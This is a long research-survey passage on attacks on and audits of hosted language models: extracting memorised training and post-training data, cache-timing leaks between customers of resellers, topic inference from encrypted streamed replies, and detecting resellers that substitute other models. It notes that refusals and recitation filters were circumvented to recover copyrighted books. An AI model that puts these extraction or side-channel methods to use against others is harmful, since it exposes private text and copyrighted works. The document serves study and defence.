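Simple extraction, using short snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, found 36 per cent of the discoverable sequences after generating several hundred billion tokens. It also found 618 sequences that the completion test had missed, possibly because that test checked only the model's most likely continuation. Thirty per cent of the sample was discoverable, whereas earlier studies had found roughly 1 per cent for the full training data of many models, so the sample evidently contains an unusual amount of memorised text.

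Both tests need a minimum match length, because short matches happen by chance. Nasr and colleagues looked for overlaps between their training collections and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that and required 50. Cooper describes 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the standard in the field. However, the tester learns nothing about a chatbot's training from even a long match if the chatbot copied the text from the prompt.

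### What post-training changes

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the next-token loss to example conversations. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well. The finished model responds to requests instead of simply continuing text. It may decline to recite a book, but neither stage necessarily erases what the model stored earlier.

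A model can forget memorised text if it trains on other data for long enough, but Nasr and colleagues point out that this may take several passes. Post-training is usually far shorter than pre-training, so much of the memorised text is likely to survive. Safety training may also conflict with other objectives or cover fewer kinds of input than pre-training.

### Why ChatGPT looked safe in 2023

Nasr and colleagues first prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, a model used in ChatGPT at the time, with the same kind of random snippets that had worked on open models. Only 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it produced were part of long passages copied from public text, a smaller share than for any open model they had tested, including some far smaller ones. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without the chat format, the share was 0.85 per cent, about 40 times as high.

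OpenAI's chat model might have memorised much less, or its post-training might have hidden what it had memorised. The researchers then found a type of prompt that made the model drop its chat style and produce memorised training text about 150 times as often as in the ordinary test. They collected more than 10,000 different passages with $200 worth of requests.

OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the researchers checked these passages against four public collections of training text instead. They combined the collections into one of nine terabytes and built an index of every position in it, sorted by the text that begins there. A program can search such an index the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens and excluded text with little information, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers.

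A match doesn't show which copy of a passage OpenAI used, but matches this long are very unlikely to be coincidences. The method is more likely to miss memorised text than to label other text as memorised. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 of them, but only 70 were in the nine terabytes.

The longest passage, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others included complete poems, program code and an exact bitcoin address. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9 per cent contained memorised examples, including telephone numbers and email addresses.

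The 10,000 passages were probably a small part of what the model had memorised, because 93 per cent of them had appeared only once. The Good–Turing rule, a standard statistical method, estimates the chance that the next find will be new from the share of all finds that have occurred once. Here that chance was roughly four in five. Nasr and colleagues used it to estimate that the model had memorised at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. They also suggested a figure in the hundreds of millions, but this assumes that further searching would have followed the same curve as for GPT-Neo 6B.

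Finally, they took the 1,000 longest passages from the chat model, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and asked both models to complete them. The chat model completed 3.5 per cent exactly, while the instruct model completed 75 per cent. An ordinary completion test would therefore have missed over 90 per cent of the passages that the chat model had reproduced. The result also suggests that both models learned the passages in pre-training, since OpenAI probably used different data for their post-training.

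The prompt worked on one model from 2023 but not on the other commercial models the researchers tried. The comparison between the two models is more widely useful because a provider can run a completion test on its own model before post-training, when hidden memorisation is easiest to find. Outside testers can seldom do this because companies rarely offer the earlier version.

### Long passages from four commercial models

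In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model only a short passage from the start of a book and prompted it to produce the rest over many replies.

Over tens of thousands of words, even a good copy contains small differences, so the researchers measured "near-verbatim recall". Their program finds matching runs of words in the same order, joins runs separated by only a few differing words and discards any block shorter than 100 words. The score is then

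near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book.

Suppose a model reproduces the first 400 words of a 1,000-word story. Later it writes runs of 60 and 70 matching words with one changed word between them, and near the end it copies an isolated run of 50 words. The program joins the runs of 60 and 70 into a block of 130 and discards the run of 50. The score is (400 + 130) / 1,000, or 53 per cent.

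For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the researchers reported these results:

| Model | How it yielded the text | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After the researchers circumvented its refusals | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On direct request | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | On direct request | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
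| GPT-4.1 | After the researchers circumvented its refusals | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers didn't have the companies' training data. But matching blocks of thousands of words are strong evidence by themselves that a model was trained on the text, since guessing couldn't plausibly produce them. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening.

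*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most of the experiments recovered at most 10 per cent of the target book, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel from 2012, failed at the first step on every model. By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94 per cent of each of four books, two of them still under copyright in the United States.

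A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 scored only 1.3 per cent for *A Game of Thrones*, but that amounts to about 3,700 words. The score also doesn't count looser copying. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same novel but wrote scenes that used the novel's characters and plot in different words, and such paraphrasing might matter in a copyright case.

Readers can't use the table to rank the models by how much they memorised. The researchers adjusted the settings for each model to recover as much as they could, mostly reported the best single run, and put more effort into some models than others. In the main test, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0 per cent partly reflects how early it began to refuse. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and repeated refused requests. A fair ranking would need the same procedure and effort for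 every model, on a much larger set of books. All four models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to their successors.

### A disputed claim about fine-tuned models

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can make the model output memorised text that post-training had made it rarely produce. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javi Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

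*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some authors' books and then testing them on others. The paper reports that, by its main measure, the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book that wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

Cooper argues that this figure is invalid. The measure counts matches of only five words. The researchers split each book into excerpts and gave the model a detailed summary of each, about half the excerpt's length and in the same order. They generated 100 versions per excerpt and counted a word in the book as covered if any version matched it. The program removed some phrases that also occurred in the summary, but a summary can lead a model to the original wording even without containing it.

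A calculation shows why five words are too few. Suppose a summary is so detailed that a model with no memory of the book guesses each word correctly half the time. Its chance of matching a particular run of five words is 3 per cent in one attempt but 96 per cent in 100 attempts. For a run of 37 words, the chance is less than one in a billion even after 100 attempts. Real words aren't independent and the true hit rate is unknown, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how much of the 85 to 90 per cent is spurious. Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training would help to estimate that share, and Cooper criticises the study for not including such a control.

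Cooper isn't neutral, having co-written both the ChatGPT study and the one on four commercial models, and helped to develop competing measures. But readers can check the objection against the measure's definition. Cooper also accepts that some of the matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine extraction.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports that the three models reproduced similar parts of the books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their per-book extraction rates. This could reflect shared training data, as the paper argues, but the same summaries could also help all three models guess the same phrases. About 90 per cent of the reproduced passages longer than 150 words, which are hard to guess, had no exact match in two large web collections, while 80 of the 81 test books appear in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. This suggests that the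 models were trained on complete copies, although small differences in formatting can also prevent an exact match.

### Recovering post-training data from open models

Post-training data can leak too. There is much less of it than pre-training data, but it is often more valuable to competitors because developers select it carefully to improve particular skills. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, October 2025) showed that some open models readily reproduce such data.

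The researchers relied on the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's. Developers usually introduce this formatting only in post-training, so a model associates it with text from that stage. When the researchers gave the models only the formatting that starts a user's message, the models generated a question and answered it. Many of the questions closely resembled real training examples.

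The researchers found the closest training example to each generated text by comparing their embeddings. One generated arithmetic problem had the same question and correct answer as a training example but different wrong options. Comparing individual characters gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for an approximate copy, while comparing embeddings gave 0.99. The researchers estimate that comparing characters would have missed at least nine in ten of the memorised examples.

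Embeddings can lead to the opposite mistake, because a new problem built on a familiar template may look like a copy. The researchers chose a strict threshold of 0.95 after inspecting examples by hand, but the choice is still a judgement. The exact text matters for a telephone number or a page of a novel, but a competitor who wants good training examples can use a close variant just as well.

To test this, the researchers generated about 930,000 examples with an OLMo 2 model and used them to train another OLMo 2 model that had not been post-trained. They compared that model with one trained on the original data.

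| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The extracted data worked about as well on several tests but clearly worse on instruction following. Gemini 2.5 had first filtered and processed the examples, which may have improved them.

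Data from reinforcement learning leaked as well, which surprised Barbero and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the training text, but reinforcement learning rewards good answers, so there is no obvious reason for a model to memorise the questions. Even so, the model Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of it generating some questions rose from about 1 in 100 billion before reinforcement learning to about 1 in 100,000 afterwards. The researchers couldn't explain the mechanism.

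The method doesn't work directly on hosted services because they add the formatting themselves and don't let customers control it. Customers can still train a new model on a hosted model's ordinary answers. If some of those answers repeat post-training data, the new model learns from that data indirectly.

### Testing for benchmark contamination

A benchmark is a set of questions that researchers use to compare models. If the questions and answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Most tests for contamination need log-probabilities, which many providers no longer return. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) described a method that needs only the model's chosen token.

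The tester gives the model part of a document and has it predict the next token, then repeats the request with extracts from similar documents placed in front. If the model wasn't trained on the document, the extracts often help it predict the token correctly. If it has memorised the document, it may already predict the right token without the extracts, and adding them can make its prediction worse.

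The score is the share of changed predictions that became worse:

score = predictions made worse / (predictions made worse + predictions improved).

In one example with a small open model, the extracts worsened 11 predictions and improved 2 on a patent text from the model's training data, a score of 85 per cent. On a patent text from 2025 that the model hadn't seen, they worsened 1 and improved 10, a score of 9 per cent.

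Only about one prediction in ten changes, so testing every position wastes most of the requests. Lau and colleagues chose 16 positions per document from words that also appeared, in the same order, in the extracts. This took about a third as many requests as choosing positions at random. For 100 documents, the test takes at most 3,200 requests (100 × 16 × 2).

The method distinguished training collections from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95 on 11 open models without post-training. A test of whether the models could continue passages word for word reached only 0.73. The best method using log-probabilities, which the new method does not use, reached 0.96.

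Part of this success may come from differences in subject or style, because the unseen collections were newer than the training data. Lau and colleagues argue that such differences wouldn't easily explain why relevant extracts made predictions worse. The scores also largely held after post-training, staying the same or improving for four of the five models tested but falling from 0.91 to 0.86 for OLMo 7B. This fits the ChatGPT result, in which the weights still contained text that rarely appeared in answers.

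The method didn't work reliably on commercial models. Lau and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The test requires prefill, a feature that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. The two Claude models still replied as an assistant in 93 per cent of the requests without extracts and produced the expected token at only about 1 per cent of positions. For the other three, text that the researchers expected to be in the training data scored about the same as text from 2026.

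MMLU, a benchmark that has been on the web for years, scored no higher than the new text on any of the five. This isn't evidence that the companies kept it out of their training data, because strong models predict familiar text so well that the extracts change few answers, leaving little to count. Some providers have also withdrawn prefill from newer models. An outside tester may therefore learn more by writing new questions of similar difficulty and checking whether the model scores lower on them.

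### Deduplication and output matching

Training on repeated text rewards memorisation, so developers can remove the repeats beforehand. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythia, each trained with and without this deduplication. They generated a billion tokens from each version and estimated how many different memorised sequences further searching would find.

| Model | Memorised share of output | Estimated number of different sequences |
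|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.45% | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.58% | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.55% | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.60% | 6.76 million |

Deduplication reduced the estimated total by 5 per cent in the smaller model and hardly at all in the larger one. Memorised text made up a slightly larger share of the output, which the researchers couldn't explain. They attribute the small benefit to coarse deduplication. If a developer removes only duplicate documents, a licence notice in 1,000 different programs remains, because the programs differ. A finer method could search for repeated passages within documents. It would still leave text that occurs once in the data but is used again on every training pass, and a developer would have to retrain a finished model to benefit from it.

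Output matching works on a finished model. A program compares each answer with an index of protected text and withholds long copied passages. The provider has an advantage over outside researchers because it can index its actual training data. The index can be large. The one for the nine terabytes of public text took up 45 terabytes.

The provider must also decide how close a match should be. An exact comparison can miss a copy with small differences, like the 130-word block in the story example. A looser comparison catches more copies but may also block a Bible verse, a standard contract clause or a correctly attributed quotation. Comparing embeddings would detect similar meaning, but the provider might then withhold an original answer to a common question.

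Ahmed and colleagues found that Google's protection against reciting copyrighted text stopped some early runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later runs still produced most of *Harry Potter*. A provider could make its check stricter by adding up the matching text across a whole conversation, because hundreds of consecutive passages from a novel amount to a copy even though a few sentences may be a harmless quotation. The provider would then have to keep some record of earlier answers, which customers with confidential work may not want.

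Output matching also leaves the memorised text in the weights, which may matter legally. In a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights, a German court ruled that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. If the ruling stands, blocking the text in answers may not be enough to comply with the law.

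## What knowledge of caching and serving reveals

Providers serve many customers from the same machines and save money by reusing earlier computation, so response times and token counts can show that somebody else recently sent the same text. Most providers also send an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it, so the sizes of encrypted packets can reveal the subject of a conversation.

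### Why a shared beginning saves work

In each transformer layer, every token position produces two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model consults when it processes later positions. Today's chat models generally read from left to right, so a position can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones:

key and value at position i = a function of tokens 1 to i only.

If two prompts begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the keys and values for those positions are identical, so the provider can store them after the first request and reuse them for the second. If each word is one token, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France was" share four reusable positions. "Is the capital of France" shares none with either, because its first token differs and every later position depends on the first.

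The service has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything, so a cache hit mainly shortens the wait for the first token. In the CacheProbe experiments, Fahey used prompts of 4,096 tokens, of which the first 3,891 could match, so a hit left only 205 to process. But the wait also includes network delays and queues, so the difference a customer sees can be small. At the provider Fireworks, the average wait fell from 0.445 to 0.403 seconds, a change too small to notice in a single reply.

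OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on most of its recent models, according to its current caching guide. On GPT-5.6 and later, a prompt needs at least 1,024 tokens to qualify, and the discount lasts for at least 30 minutes. OpenAI stores the cached keys and values on individual machines. A request that reaches a different machine misses the cache, so a miss is weak evidence that nobody sent the text before.

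### Who shares the cache

A provider has to decide whose requests may reuse whose stored work.

| Customers who share a cache | Who could learn from a hit | What a hit would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One user only | That user | Nothing new |
| Everyone in one organisation | Colleagues, or users of an app that runs on the organisation's account | Somebody in the organisation recently sent the same opening |
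| All customers | Anyone with an API key | Somebody, possibly a competitor, recently sent the same opening |

The middle row can be riskier than it looks. A company's medical app may serve thousands of patients who don't know each other, but the provider sees them all as one organisation.

A hit doesn't identify the sender, and the person looking for it must already know a long opening word for word. The leak can still do harm, because many programs put long public instructions before the user's private request. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 17 such openings from the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, all longer than 1,024 tokens. A competitor who got a hit on a confidential template would also learn that some company is using it.

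### The audit of 17 providers

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers for caching and cache sharing. Their test compares response times for prompts that could be in the cache with those for prompts that could not. To find out who shared a cache, they could vary the relationship between the two senders, from the same user to colleagues in one organisation to unconnected customers.

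Timing tests detected caching at eight of 17 providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. With a significance threshold of 0.00000001, the chance of even one false detection in 17 tests is about 1 in 6 million, if only caching can make the two sets of timings differ. The test may have missed caches at the other nine providers, as it missed DeepSeek's.

The same timings indicated that one of OpenAI's embedding models is decoder-only, meaning that it reads from left to right like a chat model. In such a model, the keys and values for the beginning of a passage stay valid when the end changes, so the provider can reuse them. Some other embedding models read in both directions, so every position draws on the whole passage. Changing one word at the end then changes the keys and values throughout, and the provider can't reuse the beginning.

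| Second passage | Two-way model | Decoder-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | Can be faster | Can be faster |
| Same beginning, different end | No faster | Can be faster |
| Different from the first word | No faster | No faster |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two designs. Gu and colleagues found faster replies for passages that shared only their beginning, and inferred that the model was decoder-only. They would have learned much less from finding no speed-up, because a decoder-only model without a cache would also have shown none.

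### Sharing through a reseller

Fahey's tests from November and December 2025 suggest that direct access had become safer, at least at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Each test had 250 pairs of requests, and all three providers showed caching within an account but no detectable sharing between accounts. The result changed when the requests went through OpenRouter, which by default forwards its customers' prompts with its own provider credentials.

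| Route, with two separate customers | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the provider | None detected | None detected | None detected |
| OpenRouter, with its pooled credentials | Hits in 100% of requests | Timing difference, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Hits in 4.8% of requests |
| OpenRouter, with each customer's own credentials | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The provider treats everyone behind one set of credentials as one organisation, so its own separation between customers no longer helps.

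The paper's text gives p-values of at least 0.13 for sharing between accounts on direct routes, but its table gives 0.0083 for Groq. According to the text, Fireworks also reports no cached-token counts, but the table lists one Fireworks test as based on them. These inconsistencies and Groq's unexpectedly slow cache hits make the individual figures less dependable, but they don't change the overall pattern.

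The OpenAI result is harder to judge. Fahey had decided to count sharing as detected only if more than half of the requests showed a hit, and only 12 of 250 (4.8 per cent) did. But each prompt was thousands of random letters long, so two were very unlikely to match by chance, and even 12 hits need an explanation. If the rate had been the same with customers' own credentials, the chance of finding no hits in 250 independent requests would have been about 1 in 200,000.

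Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with more controls. They owned both accounts, Alice and Bob, and used the token counts in the usage data instead of timings. Alice sent a new random text, Bob sent the same text, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent an unrelated one. If Bob's first request reported cached tokens and the unrelated one didn't, the two accounts shared a cache. If only Alice's repeat was a hit, the cache worked but Bob couldn't reach her entry. If her repeat missed as well, the trial was inconclusive, because the cache might never have stored the text.

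Sharing occurred in all five trials with OpenRouter's pooled credentials and in none with separate credentials. Across 28 widely used models on OpenRouter, the researchers found sharing on at least one route for 12 models and no sharing on the tested route for one. Results for 11 models were inconclusive and four models were not tested, so nobody can tell from these results how common sharing is.

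Comparing pooled with personal credentials doesn't prove that pooling causes cache sharing, because a customer who switches to personal credentials may also get different machines, capacity and routing. At one provider reached directly, the researchers changed only the credentials or only a label that affects the cache. Cache sharing occurred in all five trials when both were the same and in none of ten when either differed. Five open-source programs that companies use to forward requests to providers didn't give each customer separate credentials by default.

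A shared cache could let someone recover unknown text, as well as confirm known text, by testing guesses about what comes next. Sun and colleagues recovered eight words of a secret they had planted, choosing each word from four known options. This took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 options for each word, they estimate it would take 98,370 requests, and the entry would have to stay in the cache throughout. They found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a commercial service.

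### Keeping customers apart

A reseller can't always give each customer a separate cache by opening more accounts. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace, but an organisation can have only 100, so a reseller with 101 customers would have to put at least two in the same workspace.

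A better solution is for the reseller to attach a secret label to each customer's requests and for the provider to reuse stored work only among requests with the same label. OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` setting can carry such a label. Fahey described it as a routing hint that couldn't guarantee isolation, and Sun and colleagues still found no security guarantee for it in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's guide recommended separate keys on GPT-5.6 and later to help prevent users from probing each other's prompts. The guide calls the result separate cache accounting, which might cover only the reported counts, so a tester should also check response times.

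Keeping customers' caches separate costs money because their prompts often contain the same harmless text, such as an assistant's public instructions. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, fully separate caches raised the cost of input to between 2.29 and 3.14 times that of unrestricted sharing. Sharing only the public opening raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. But the reseller must know where the private text begins, and a template that inserts a customer's name near the top would leave little text to share.

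Providers can also hide cache hits by delaying responses. *Mirage* (2026) proposes adding the delays at the API gateway, where requests enter the service, so that the delays don't hold up the computation. This would help against timing attacks, but a customer who gets a discount for cached tokens could still recognise a cache hit from the bill.

One customer can learn from another's cache entry without inspecting it. OpenRouter argues in *Is implicit caching prompt retention* that automatic caching isn't data retention, because the stored numbers are temporary and nobody can inspect them outside the model's computation. This is a reasonable answer to a customer who worries about stored records, but it doesn't rule out this kind of leak. OpenRouter also lists which services use such caching so that customers can avoid them.

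The studies don't show how often two real customers' requests reach the same cache. Fahey sent both accounts' requests to a chosen provider. OpenRouter's *Prompt caching* explains that, in normal use, the company tries to keep each account with the provider that served it before, so two customers of the same model may use different providers. But someone looking for cache hits can also choose the provider.

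### What encrypted replies reveal

Cache leaks benefit other customers. A different group can watch the network itself, such as an internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi. They can't read the messages, because nearly all services encrypt them with a protocol called TLS, but they can see when each packet arrives and how large it is. TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes C:

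size of encrypted message = size of original message + C.

Suppose a service sends each token in its own packet and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". Including the spaces before words, the tokens have 3, 8, 3, 7, 3 and 6 characters. The observer sees packet sizes equal to these numbers plus a constant C. From the sizes alone, the observer can rule out " Lyon" as the last token because it has 5 characters, but can't distinguish " Paris" from " Milan", which also has 6.

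Over a whole paragraph, the token lengths rule out most possible wordings. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss and his colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from these lengths. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), they reconstructed 29 per cent of the responses from commercial assistants and inferred the topic of 55 per cent.

Many services now put several tokens in each packet, which hides the length of each token. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer could still recognise a topic. They sent 28 hosted models 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, each sent 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. To keep the cache from affecting the timings, they made every prompt unique by inserting spaces at random. They trained programs to recognise the topic from packet sizes and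 timings, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

The researchers scored the programs by the area under the precision–recall curve. Perfect recognition scores 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent in this experiment. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 97 per cent. Scores were lower for Amazon's Nova models and Google's Gemini models, between 71 and 84 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, but Nova Pro apparently sent one, so grouping tokens can't be the only protection.

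McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,001 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant conversations without any false alarms. This projection is fragile. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been available for testing, a single false alarm among them would have reduced the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic) from 100 to 19 per cent when the observer finds a fifth of the relevant conversations. The researchers advise a cautious reading, and also point out that a real observer could collect more training data or watch the same person over many conversations.

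### Repairs to streamed replies

McDonald and Bar Or compared three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both easy to read and hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

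Sending five or more tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. None of the defences worked completely, because random padding hides packet sizes but not timing, and larger groups of tokens still differ from one answer to another. *NetEcho* (2025) makes the related point that an observer who can estimate how many tokens a packet holds can still use its total length.

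The content delivery company Cloudflare had already added random padding in March 2024, after the work by Weiss and colleagues. OpenAI and xAI made repairs in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, with OpenAI and Microsoft also using random padding. Other providers declined to act or didn't answer. All the measurements in *Whisper Leak* predate these repairs, so the scores don't describe the repaired services. McDonald and Bar Or judged that, with Microsoft's padding, the methods then known were probably no longer a practical danger.

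Some ways of speeding up a model leave traces that an observer can use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model accepts four, the service can send all four at once, but if it rejects the second, the service sends only the first and a correction. Predictable text therefore travels in larger groups than surprising text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) found that this pattern remained when every token was padded to the same size, and the researchers could still identify prompts and responses with more than 50 per cent accuracy.

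A customer who doesn't need to see words appear live can turn streaming off. Someone watching the network traffic then sees only one total size and one total time for each response, which is far less information than streaming exposes. The total time may still reveal which language a translation service was asked for, because the same content can need more tokens in one language than another. A tester can check for these leaks safely by recording the network traffic of only their own requests.

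### Whether the service runs the model it names

A customer who pays for an expensive model could receive a cheaper one. The risk is greatest with resellers, because the customer has no direct contact with the company that runs the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest seller could make this hard to prove. The seller could switch models for only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. The seller could also use a quantised copy of the expensive model, which stores the weights with fewer digits and gives nearly the same answers.

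To check which model a service is running, a tester can compare its answers with those of a trusted reference. This is more reliable than asking the model for its name, since a hidden instruction can supply any name. Language models answer partly at random, so the tester has to compare distributions of answers. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed model equality testing, which collects answers to the same prompts from the service and the reference and applies a statistical test to the two sets.

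*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service, but the tester must be able to run the reference model. Suppose the tester generates 99 answers to each prompt with the reference model and uses a numerical score to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Over 200 prompts, about 20 answers should land in the top ten places. If 60 do, the service is probably generating text differently. The test works with ordinary prompts, so a dishonest seller can't easily recognise it.

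However, a provider can change the distribution of a model's answers without replacing the model. In the example of the French capital, the model answered "Paris" 66.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 86.7 per cent at 0.5. In 1,000 answers at each temperature, a tester would expect 665 and 867 to be "Paris", a difference of about 11 standard errors. The test would correctly show that the distributions differ, but the tester would be wrong to accuse the provider of substituting another model.

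*API-TAIL* (2026) notes that, besides the temperature, an honest provider may choose how many unlikely tokens to exclude, how strongly to penalise repetition, which hidden instructions to add and which software to run. Providers rarely document all of these choices, so comparing a service with a single reference set-up confuses ordinary differences with fraud. The tester should ask whether any reasonable set-up of the named model could have produced the answers, which is harder to settle.

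### Obscure facts as a fingerprint

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that change little with the set-up but differ between models. They used numerical facts at the edge of what a model can recall. Every good model gives the correct height of Mount Everest, so that question can't tell them apart. If a question is too obscure, the model gives a different number each time. On questions between these extremes, a model may keep giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models give different answers.

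In an experiment with four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84 to 93 per cent of the time. The other models gave the same answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time. When the facts were too obscure, a model repeated its own answers only 39 to 45 per cent of the time.

To build a test, the researchers have the reference model generate facts, keep those it answers consistently under several set-ups, and then measure how often it still contradicts itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they kept 224 questions, and the model contradicted itself on three (1.3 per cent). Because three is a small number, they use the rate's upper 99 per cent confidence limit, about 4.4 per cent, instead of the measured rate, and flag a service only if its mismatches would be unlikely even at that limit. With 224 valid answers, this requires at least 16 mismatches, about five times as many as the reference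 produced.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 hosted models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Another 28 such comparisons in September 2026 also produced none. The first 16 results alone are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 17 per cent, and all 44 together lower that limit to about 7 per cent. Once the questions were ready, a single audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

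They then changed the instructions, temperature and supplied documents to imitate real products, and compared their method with four others. One was model equality testing. The others were LLMmap, which recognises models from their replies to fixed questions, ZeroPrint, which measures how answers change when the prompt changes slightly, and IRIS, which looks for habits in a model's random choices.

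| Method | False alarms in 30 honest comparisons | Substitutions found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| Model equality testing | 29 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |

The comparison somewhat favours KBF, because KBF's inventors ran it and had designed their method to ignore this kind of variation. Model equality testing is meant to detect any difference in the output, so it is working as intended when it flags a changed instruction. But 29 false alarms in 30 would make the result useless to a customer who wants to know whether a reseller has switched models.

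KBF can also pass a service that runs a lower-precision copy of the model, because its decisions remained stable in most of the further tests, which included quantised models. The rank-based test, by contrast, is meant to detect quantisation. Which test a customer needs depends on what the seller promised. A quantised copy may be acceptable if the contract names only the model, but not if the customer paid for full precision.

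A seller that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch, and one that does so for one request in ten would often escape detection. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF detected cheap substitutes 95 per cent of the time once they handled 15 to 34 per cent of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes of similar quality, the threshold was 22 to 55 per cent.

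### What the checks found at resellers

Fang and colleagues checked 28 model offerings on six unnamed reseller platforms and flagged seven, of which six were Claude models and one was GLM-4.7. They flagged none of the GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash offerings. On one platform, the mismatch rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.9 per cent, against 4.3 per cent for the reference, and it's hard to think of an ordinary setting that would cause such a gap. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, at 8.2 and 9.0 per cent, and deserve much less weight.

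Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. On average, about 16 per cent of answers from the cheaper versions didn't match the reference, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the more expensive ones. This is some further evidence of substitution, but cheaper servers or extra instructions added only to the low-priced service would also explain it. The earlier audit found signs of deliberately lengthened answers at GPT resellers, which have a similar range of possible explanations.

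The reference answers can also cause a false alarm. Fang and colleagues obtained theirs through OpenRouter, with the provider fixed, so they relied on one reseller to route requests correctly while they checked others. If the original company updates its model after the tester records the answers, an honest reseller will seem to be serving a different model. A web search tool can have the same effect because it corrects the mistakes that identify the model.

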